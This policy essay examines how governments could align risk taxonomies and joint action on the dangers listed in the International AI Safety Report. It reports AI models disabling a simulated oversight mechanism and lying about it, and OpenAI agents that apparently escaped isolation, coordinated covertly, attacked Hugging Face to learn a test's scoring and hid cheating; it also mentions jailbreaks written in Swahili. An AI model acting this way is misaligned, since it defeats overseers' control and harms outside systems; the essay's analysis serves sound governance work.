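# How governments can coordinate their response to the risks in the International AI Safety Report

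## What the International AI Safety Report covers and why its risks cross borders

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review, written for governments, of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well the available safeguards work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do many kinds of task, from conversation and translation to writing software or operating a computer. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report. Two editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026.

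The Report does not recommend policies. Governments that accept its account of the risks still have to agree on what to do, and a government acting alone can only partly protect its citizens from several of these risks.

### Origin, authors and mandate

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. It was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila is the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and some of the Report's support staff work there. The rest work at the UK AI Security Institute because the UK government commissioned the work, as the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety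 Report noted at publication. The UK body is an AI safety institute, a government-backed organisation that tests advanced AI. Several countries have one, though the names vary (the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), and some work together in an international network.

A team of just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, among them China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Ukraine, nominated members to an Expert Advisory Panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (web page, 2025, updated June 2026) lists Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as Australia's nominee. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD),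 the panel helped shape the report's scope and reviewed drafts. The writers kept full discretion over the content, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, so a seat on the panel commits a government to very little.

The United States is not on the list of nominating countries, although its Department of Commerce appeared on the 2025 edition. When the new edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final text. It is unclear whether Washington objected to the content or was pulling back from international agreements in general. Its absence is probably a small loss to the science, because researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The absence matters more politically,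 because most frontier models come from the United States, and the government with the most direct authority over their developers is no longer among the Report's supporters.

The Report deliberately avoids recommending policies. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The Report offers the same facts to governments inclined either way and leaves the choice to them. Some summaries present its findings as recommendations. IISD, for instance, wrote that the Report "recommends" layering several safeguards. The Report does present layers as more robust than any single safeguard, but as a finding about how organisations manage risk, not an instruction to governments.

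### Eight risks under three headings

The 2026 edition covers "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition included. Bengio and colleagues sort the eight remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They warn that these categories overlap and that a listed risk is not necessarily likely or severe.

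Malicious use means using AI to cause harm on purpose. The most familiar form is criminal use of AI-generated content, such as cloned voices in telephone fraud, fake images for blackmail, and sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Researchers have documented many cases of such criminal use but cannot say how common it is, because most evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

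The second risk, influence and manipulation, is the use of AI to change what people believe or do without their full awareness. The laboratory evidence for this risk is good, but evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. In an experiment with almost 77,000 participants, conversations with AI models moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Yet only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media appears to be AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people shared the output widely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that distributing propaganda has always been more expensive than producing it.

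There is strong evidence that criminal groups and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. It is harder to establish whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging, because better detection would also make the figures rise.

AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, though this is stronger evidence of the model's knowledge than of what a novice could build with its help. Early trials that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no difference. A later trial found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with tasks used as proxies for acquiring a biological weapon. Larger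 studies are scarce, partly because the research could break national security law or a weapons treaty. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out this danger.

Malfunctions are harms from systems that fail or act outside their intended limits. The everyday ones are reliability failures, such as invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. There is plenty of direct evidence of these failures. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Mistakes are more dangerous in AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal with little human supervision, because the damage can be done before anyone sees the mistake.

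The other malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Nobody has observed this, so the evidence comes from theory and experiments. Experts disagree sharply about the risk. Some take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others think the whole scenario is implausible. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The researchers designed the scenario to elicit such behaviour, so the experiment shows what models can do under pressure, but not how often they would do it unprompted.

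In the Report, systemic risks are those that come from the wide deployment of AI across society, whereas EU law uses the term for large-scale harm that the most powerful models might cause. The Report covers two systemic risks, disruption of labour markets and harm to human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them. By one estimate, AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but several others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. On autonomy, one clinical study found that doctors became about 6% worse at spotting tumours unaided after some three months of working with AI support. There are few such studies, and most are short. Researchers have not agreed on how to define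 or measure autonomy in dealings with AI.

The evidence is strongest for frequent harms that affect one person or organisation at a time, and weakest for biological weapons and loss of control, where a single event could be catastrophic. Governments that demand the same standard of proof for all eight risks would therefore act last on those with the largest possible losses.

### How the risks cross borders

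Developing a leading general-purpose AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few countries have companies that can build one, but the products sell almost everywhere. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million people use ChatGPT each week. A flaw in a widely sold model is present in all its markets, and some flaws show up mainly far from the developer. In tests, chatbots behaved harmfully more often when the conversation was in a language with little training data, as is the case for many languages of the Global South. Researchers have also bypassed safeguards by writing harmful requests in languages such as Swahili. A regulator in Nairobi may see the consequences, but the company that holds the training data and internal test results, and can retrain the model, is under another government's law.

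Trade can spread the economic effects further. If firms in rich countries automate services they used to buy from abroad, workers may lose income in places where hardly anyone uses AI. This is a projection, and nobody has measured such losses yet.

Risks also cross borders when models are copied. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can keep the weights private or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Publication cannot be undone. A user anywhere can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines, where no company or authority can monitor its use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, after releases in 2025 by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba and by OpenAI. If that is right,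 keeping a dangerous capability private gives other countries some months to prepare, but once one developer publishes a model with that capability, people in every country can use it.

Keeping weights private does not close this route completely. Developers can use distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Open weights also have benefits, because they let researchers and companies without large budgets study and adapt advanced AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the 2026 edition that responsible openness is essential for the Global South. Countries therefore disagree about open weights partly because their interests differ, not only because of the risks, and more evidence on misuse will not remove that disagreement.

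Attackers can also be in a different country from their victims. A voice clone works over any telephone line, and underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools to buyers with little skill. In a typical case, the victim's police have evidence of the harm and the AI provider has a record of how its model was used, but neither can reach the offender. Security researchers have also found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs in order to rewrite itself. The provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account, but if the provider is abroad, the government of the country under attack can only ask it to do so. An infection caused by a biological weapon can itself spread from one country to others before anyone has identified it.

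The last way risks cross borders is through competition, which can weaken the safeguards themselves. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important and may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow their own developers if they believe others will not follow. This argument rests more on incentives than on measurement. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these last is limited. Even so, a government that fears being undercut will want assurances from others before it binds its own industry.

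### Findings that events have overtaken

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and several of its statements about capabilities are already out of date. In it, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. In the May 2026 version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that point. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the Report's statement that AI cannot carry out multi-day projects on its own now needs a qualification about reliability, since METR's figure is also for tasks completed only half the time.

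AI has advanced further in mathematics. The Report puts GPT-5's score at about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, and lists problems that require novel insight among the things AI cannot do. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. The Report's comparison of AI with non-expert persuaders is also out of date. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found AI more persuasive than champion debaters.

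The most consequential change concerns cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Report that nobody had reported general-purpose AI conducting a real attack from start to finish. In August 2026 OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on an attack from 11 to 13 July against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had concluded that a swarm of its own agents, which were taking part in a test of cyber skills, had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, so the episode falls short of loss of control as the Report defines it. But OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. That delay weakens the Report's reassurance that models that evade oversight typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

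## Agreeing on what the risks are called

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named categories. Several governments and international bodies have written one, and no two are the same. The differences matter mostly when governments work together. For example, two AI safety institutes might test the same model for "cyber risk", but one measures how much the model helps a novice write malware, while the other measures whether it attacks systems nobody told it to attack. Even if both results are sound, the institutes can't compare them.

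Incident counts have the same weakness. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that the OECD's monitor, which collects media reports of harm from AI, added about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. They warn that changes in media coverage and collection methods affect these totals. Unless the categories stay fixed, a government also cannot tell whether fraud is increasing, AI agents are failing more often, or journalists now describe more things as AI incidents.

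Agreed names matter most for laws. If one country accepts another's certificate that a developer has dealt with "systemic risk", both countries need to mean the same thing by the term. It currently has different meanings in the Report and in EU law.

### Six lists

The table below compares the two editions of the Report with four other schemes. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code specifies four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk.

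The Chinese scheme comes from TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, refined the 2024 risk classification (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) succeeded it. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products, according to a Chinese law professor in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The newest list is by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led a group of Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

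| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| The Report, 2025 | Cause and reach | Malicious use: fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks. Malfunctions: reliability, bias, loss of control. Systemic risks: labour market, global divide in AI research, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright |
| The Report, 2026 | Cause and reach | Malicious use: criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions: reliability, loss of control. Systemic risks: labour market, human autonomy |
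| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| China's Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Where the risk arises | Inherent risks of the technology; risks in its application; derivative risks to society. Version 3.0 gives AI agents and robots their own headings |
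| NIST profile, 2024 | No single principle | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environment; harmful bias and homogenisation; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; value chain |
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Impact | Misuse and Criminal Risks; Information Integrity Risks; Critical System Risks; Social Cognition and Structural Risks; Catastrophic and Existential Risks |

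The Report's second edition lists eight risks, down from thirteen in the first. It dropped the headings for bias, the research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and added one for human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most useful for emerging risks at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower scope complements the work of other bodies, above all the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, instead of duplicating it. The footnote that acknowledges the cut does not mention market concentration. In his foreword, India's technology minister still includes concentration of power among the edition's subjects, although no heading covers it.

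The frontier criterion does not fully explain which risks the 2026 edition kept. The edition dropped environmental risks but kept labour market risks, even though training the largest models also uses the most electricity. The division of work with the UN panel probably explains more. A government that reads only the 2026 list could conclude that the experts now consider discrimination or privacy less serious than they did a year earlier, but nothing in the edition supports that. A government needs the 2025 edition or the UN panel's work for those subjects.

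### Why the lists differ

Some of the differences arise because the Report sorts risks by cause, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort them by harm. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake video circulated in which a candidate, Catherine Connolly, appeared to withdraw. The Report would class this as influence and manipulation, a kind of malicious use, because somebody made the video to deceive. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use it as an example of Information Integrity Risks, because of what it does to public debate. If a chatbot had told voters the same falsehood by mistake, the Report would move the case to reliability, under malfunctions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would keep it in the same category, which covers incorrect content as well as deliberate deception. Neither side is making a mistake that argument could correct, since sorting by cause is more useful to whoever must prevent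 the next case, and sorting by harm is more useful to whoever must help the people affected.

*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, contrasts three further principles for organising AI rules. South Korea's AI law is organised by where people use AI, and covers ten fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The debate in the US Congress is about how powerful a model is. China's framework increasingly regulates what AI does. An agent that moves from a hospital's booking system to a bank's payment system would be hard to classify by field.

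The same term can also have different meanings, and "systemic risk" is the worst case. In the Report, it covers the effects of wide deployment, such as lost jobs. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice specifies four systemic risks, but the Report puts three of them under malicious use and the fourth, loss of control, under malfunctions. Financial regulators use the term for the failure of many institutions at once, as do Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh when they discuss banks that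 rely on the same few AI suppliers.

The ambiguity of "loss of control" is less obvious, which may make the term more dangerous in a negotiation. The Report uses it only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under the Code of Practice, it is enough that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, in May 2026 three Chinese ministries and regulators named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and required developers to be able to detect, block and recover from it. A loss of control from which the developer is expected to recover is a much milder event than the one described in the Report. Delegations could easily agree to prevent loss of control while understanding their duties differently.

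Translation makes this worse, because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word appears in both TC260's name and the title of its framework, but the official English is "Cybersecurity" in the first and "Safety" in the second. In the English version of the framework, the third class of risks is "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in another, though the Chinese term is the same. English-speaking governments have used the choice between "safety" and "security" to signal priorities. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The international network of institutes avoided the choice in December 2025 by taking a name with neither word in it.

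The differences in vocabulary reflect political disagreements that better definitions will not settle. TC260 counts it as a safety failure if an attacker can make a model produce illegal information, and China's 2023 rules for generative AI services prohibit content that incites the subversion of state power. A joint test for "illegal output" would therefore lower a model's score in China for an answer that is lawful in France. OhmyNews finds several such entries in Framework 3.0 that have no counterpart in American documents, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and "information cocoons", the closed circles of content that users and algorithms build together. American policy has moved the other way. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion,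 and to climate change from its general AI risk framework. Three of the twelve headings in NIST's generative AI profile (information integrity, harmful bias and the environment) cover much the same subjects.

It is hardly disputed that a few companies supply most of the chips and computing power that advanced AI needs, but the risk is classified in different ways. The 2025 edition of the Report treated it as market concentration, in which one failure could affect everybody. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh place it under Critical System Risks. TC260's list of the inherent risks of AI includes certain countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply. The United States would not sign a taxonomy that lists its own export policy as a safety risk, and China would have little reason to drop the entry just to agree on a common list.

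Finally, schemes differ in what they leave out. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that military uses of AI bring risks but exclude them, although they include effects on "strategic security" among catastrophic risks. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Report has no heading for such systems. Leaving out military uses makes agreement easier, because governments rarely discuss their weapons in a forum on consumer products. But it also means that an accident with a military AI agent would have no agreed name, even though its effects across a border could be as serious as those of an accident with a civilian one.

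### How much the lists have in common

Two research projects have measured the problem on a larger scale. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery and colleagues (2024), a team based at MIT, searched the academic literature and consulted experts to find existing classifications of AI risk. They found 43 and extracted every risk named in them, 777 in all. The team classified each risk by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it came before or after deployment. They also sorted the risks by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Later updates have more than doubled the number of risks.

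On average, the classifications in the first version covered about eight of the 23 subdomains (34%). Nearly a quarter covered less than 20%, and the most complete covered 70%. These figures count mentions, so they overstate agreement where two documents use the same word in different senses. They may also understate it, since many of the 43 documents had a narrow purpose and weren't meant to be complete. Still, a government that adopts one existing list without checking it against others will probably miss most of what the others contain.

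*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2024), draws its categories from policies instead. (This Yi Zeng is not the Zeng Yi who co-led the World Internet Conference report.) It collects the risks specified in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and in sixteen company policies, and sorts them into four levels, with 4 categories at the top, then 16, 45 and 314. The top four are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

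Two governments can both have rules on "content safety" without prohibiting any of the same specific kinds of content. A communiqué written at the top level may therefore record agreement that disappears when officials start to write tests. The same group wrote 5,694 test prompts covering the 314 lowest-level categories. This suggests that governments need to compare their lists at the lowest level, where political differences are also hardest to avoid.

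### One intrusion under six schemes

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of all this, because the facts are fairly well established and several bodies have since classified them. METR, which independently investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how OpenAI's cyber test was scored by its scoring program. The UN's scientific panel reviewed the episode in its first thematic brief, on 21 September. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's article about the brief, the intrusion involved breaking out of isolation, deceiving evaluators and trying to conceal cheating.

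The Report classes cyberattacks as malicious use, but nobody at OpenAI intended this attack. It therefore has to go under malfunctions, where neither of the two entries fits well. The agents were not unreliable in the everyday sense, and the episode falls short of loss of control because OpenAI contained them. The closest description is a malfunction that resembles an early form of loss of control. The same classification applies under the 2025 edition, which also puts cyber offence under malicious use.

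The same event fits loss of control fairly well under the EU's Code of Practice, since OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents for some days and the Code does not require that control be hard to regain. The event could also count as cyber offence, which the Code describes as a model enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, if "enabling" an attack is read to include carrying it out. A cautious developer would assess the event under both risks.

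NIST's profile would place the incident under information security, which includes the automated discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses. It has no heading for loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024 and set aside speculative risks of more advanced systems. That decision was reasonable then but quickly became dated. An American official who used only this list would classify the incident with ordinary hacking, and the category would not show that no hacker was involved.

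The incident fits two categories in China's Framework 3.0. Among the inherent risks of models, TC260 lists behaviour that departs from expectations, and a box there describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The box names no company, but its description closely resembles the incident. Among the risks of application, TC260 also lists autonomous cyberattacks, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms an intention to attack and carries it out. The choice of category matters because TC260 arranges its countermeasures by class. Treating the incident as an inherent risk calls for changes to the model, while treating it as a risk of application directs attention to how the agents were deployed.

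Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the intrusion under Catastrophic and Existential Risks. This is odd because they sort by impact, and an intrusion into one company that was over in three days was not a catastrophe. They seem to have classified it by what it might indicate about future systems. By its actual impact, it would fit better under Misuse and Criminal Risks, which include cyberattacks, but they define that category as harm from malicious use. The intrusion falls into several of their areas, as they say a single incident often does.

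The same three-day event in July counts as a malfunction, a systemic risk, a security problem, an inherent defect or a potential catastrophe, depending on the classification. An official comparing national statistics by category could miss that they all included the same event.

### What a crosswalk keeps and loses

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. The simple crosswalk below starts from the Report's eight risks. For the EU, it shows only the four specified risks, though the Code also requires developers to look for others.

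| The Report, 2026 | EU Code of Practice | NIST profile | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of AI-generated content | None | Obscene or abusive content, in part | Misuse and Criminal Risks |
| Influence and manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Information integrity | Information Integrity Risks |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Information security | Misuse and Criminal Risks |
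| Biological and chemical risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Misuse and Criminal Risks; Catastrophic and Existential Risks |
| Reliability | None | Confabulation | Critical System Risks, in part |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | None | Catastrophic and Existential Risks |
| Labour market | None | None | Social Cognition and Structural Risks |
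| Human autonomy | None | Human-AI configuration | Social Cognition and Structural Risks |

This works for typical cases. A British report of a criminal gang that used AI to break into a bank would reach the right office in Washington or Brussels. The empty cells are also useful because they show where a partner has no category for a risk and perhaps nobody in charge of it. The biological row has two entries in the last column because Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh put access to dangerous knowledge under misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities under catastrophic risks. Somebody has to decide which applies in each case.

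A crosswalk handles unusual incidents badly. If a British official files the Hugging Face intrusion under loss of control, NIST's list has no matching category. If the official files it under reliability, the crosswalk maps it to confabulation, NIST's word for invented facts, which is wrong. The correct NIST category is information security, but the crosswalk doesn't map any of the Report's malfunctions to it. A crosswalk translates only the label that an official chose, so it can't recover information that the label left out. Governments most need to warn each other about new kinds of incident, which are also the most likely to be lost or misclassified in this way.

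Governments would do better to exchange a few facts alongside the label, such as those in MIT's causal scheme. For the July intrusion, the record would state that an AI system acted in pursuit of a goal before it was deployed. If the record also included the target and how the attack ended, each government could place the case in its own scheme without relying on another's choice of category. The OECD's monitor partly meets this need by allowing several harm labels for one incident. The detailed format of such a record is a question for incident reporting.

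### One taxonomy, several, or a short list

A single taxonomy would let governments combine their statistics without translating between categories, but a list negotiated at the usual diplomatic speed would be out of date by the time they adopted it. The members of the World Health Organization have managed to agree on one classification of diseases, which lets researchers compare causes of death between countries, but they adopted its tenth revision in 1990 and its eleventh in 2019. TC260 has issued three versions of its framework in three years, and the Report changed its list after one year. Governments would also have to agree first on whether export controls and ideological security belong on a common list.

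Crosswalks avoid that negotiation, since each government keeps its own categories. NIST and Singapore published one in 2023 that matches NIST's framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing scheme, and NIST and Japan followed in 2024 with tables of terms and practices. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argue for mapping between frameworks and treat the existing ones as complementary. But crosswalks have to be maintained. Covering every pair of six schemes takes fifteen tables, and five of them must be revised whenever one scheme changes. Matching each scheme to a common reference, such as MIT's repository, reduces this to one table per scheme, but comparing two schemes then takes two translations. Mistakes are also easy to make. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists AI companionship as a separate systemic risk in an otherwise accurate summary of the Report, whereas the Report puts it under human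 autonomy.

The remaining option is to agree on a short list of shared priorities, with exact definitions, and leave everything else alone. Some evidence suggests this is feasible even between rivals. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Outlook India that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Scientists from China and Western countries have issued joint statements on "red lines", and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that such initiatives name unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, warned of frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, which is close to what OpenAI and METR described. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do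 About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, had already found growing concern in Framework 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. However, agreement among experts is weaker evidence than agreement among governments, and a state may accept a name for a risk while rejecting any duty attached to it.

In the crosswalk above, only three of the Report's risks have a counterpart in every column: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation. Manipulation is a poor candidate for a first list, because governments disagree about which attempts to change people's minds are harmful. Loss of control is a better candidate, even though it has no counterpart in NIST's profile, provided that governments specify whether it includes cases where the developer regains control. If they exclude such cases, the list would not cover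 the July intrusion or most of the early warnings that governments could still act on.

A short list disadvantages countries whose main worries are not on it. Discrimination, privacy and the research divide would stay in national schemes and crosswalks, where they get less attention, and the governments that care most about them are often not the ones that build frontier models. This is a reason to keep using the wider lists, but probably not to delay the short one. Officials can write exact definitions of three risks in months. They could then use crosswalks for everything else, and exchange the facts of an incident whenever the labels do not match.

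## Deciding which risks need joint action

After governments agree on a name for a risk, they still have to decide whether they need each other to reduce it. Joint action takes staff, long negotiations and sometimes sharing secrets, so governments should save it for risks that they can't reduce enough on their own. For example, a health ministry can stop its own hospitals from relying on a faulty chatbot, but it can do much less about a pathogen that somebody in another country made with a chatbot's help.

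Economists call this a public goods problem. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A low risk of pandemics is an example. A country benefits whether or not it pays, so it is tempted to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. A national government can tax everyone to fund a public good, but the economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that no world government can tax states. Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to comply. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem among AI companies, which pay for their own safety measures but capture only part of the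 benefit.

### Five types of public good

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules that matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as with a chain in which each person looks after one link. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction, published under the same title, gives this rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is what the whole community gets. Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest single contribution, and the smaller ones add nothing.

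*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies these ideas to states. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country with a suitable missile system would save everybody. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the virus can come back from any country that still has it. Slowing climate change depends on the combined effort of all countries. Barrett adds two types that concern conduct more than contributions. In mutual restraint, states agree on what they ought not to do. In coordination, they agree on a common standard, such as international time, where having the same standard matters more than which one they choose.

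With a best-shot good, a capable country may find it worth acting alone, but if several countries are capable, each may wait for another to act. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is worse for best-shot goods than for summed ones, and considerably milder for weakest-link goods. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this order. Undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods because a country that reduces its effort also lowers its own protection, so it can't rely on the efforts of others.

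This result assumes that all members want the good and can contribute their share. Between states, either assumption can fail. A government may lack inspectors, or it may earn money from firms attracted by its loose rules. Other countries then have to help or pressure it.

When the result depends on countries' combined efforts, some may leave the work to others. Anomaly (2009), a philosopher's review of Barrett's book, describes Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to 38 rich countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride, and the rich countries had no assurance that their efforts would be enough. Anomaly adds that the chemicals Montreal restricted had cheap substitutes, whereas clean energy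 was expensive. A government that wants to model an AI agreement on the Montreal Protocol should therefore check what compliance would cost as well as how the sanctions work.

### Sorting the eight risks

The types describe protective measures better than risks, so officials should begin by naming a measure. They can then ask whether their own government could carry it out effectively regardless of what other countries do. If it could, that government can handle the measure alone.

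The next step is to consider what would happen if one country did nothing while all the others did their best. If protection would collapse, the measure is a weakest-link one. If protection would fall only a little, the measure depends on the countries' summed effort. A measure is best-shot if one country's work would be enough for everybody. It is mutual restraint if countries must hold back from something profitable, and coordination if several solutions would work as long as every country adopts the same one.

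Officials also need to ask whether governments agree that the result would be good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for extending the theory to human rights and genetic enhancement, where people disagree about what is desirable. Governments can also disagree about whether measures against manipulation are desirable, which is also why manipulation was a poor candidate for a short list of shared priorities.

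The table applies the method to the Report's eight risks. The classifications are judgements, and choosing a different measure would change some of them.

| Risk | Main type | Reason | Second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of AI-generated content | Coordination | Labels on AI-generated media are most useful if platforms everywhere can read them | Weakest link: fraudsters can pick the tool with the fewest safeguards |
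| Influence and manipulation | Mutual restraint | States that run campaigns abroad could agree to leave each other's elections alone | Coordination, again on labels |
| Cyberattacks | Weakest link | Attackers can use the least protected model that is good enough | Best shot: one team can find a flaw in common software and publish the repair |
| Biological and chemical risks | Weakest link | A buyer turned away by one supplier can try a laxer one abroad | Best shot: one country can develop a vaccine that others use |
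| Reliability | Coordination | Each country can regulate what is sold there, but common tests save work | Best shot: anyone can use a good published test |
| Loss of control | Mutual restraint | A developer may gain by pressing ahead while others hold back | Weakest link: one uncontained system could harm everybody |
| Labour market | National for most measures | Governments set their own taxes, benefits and training | Summed effort: aid for countries that lose work |
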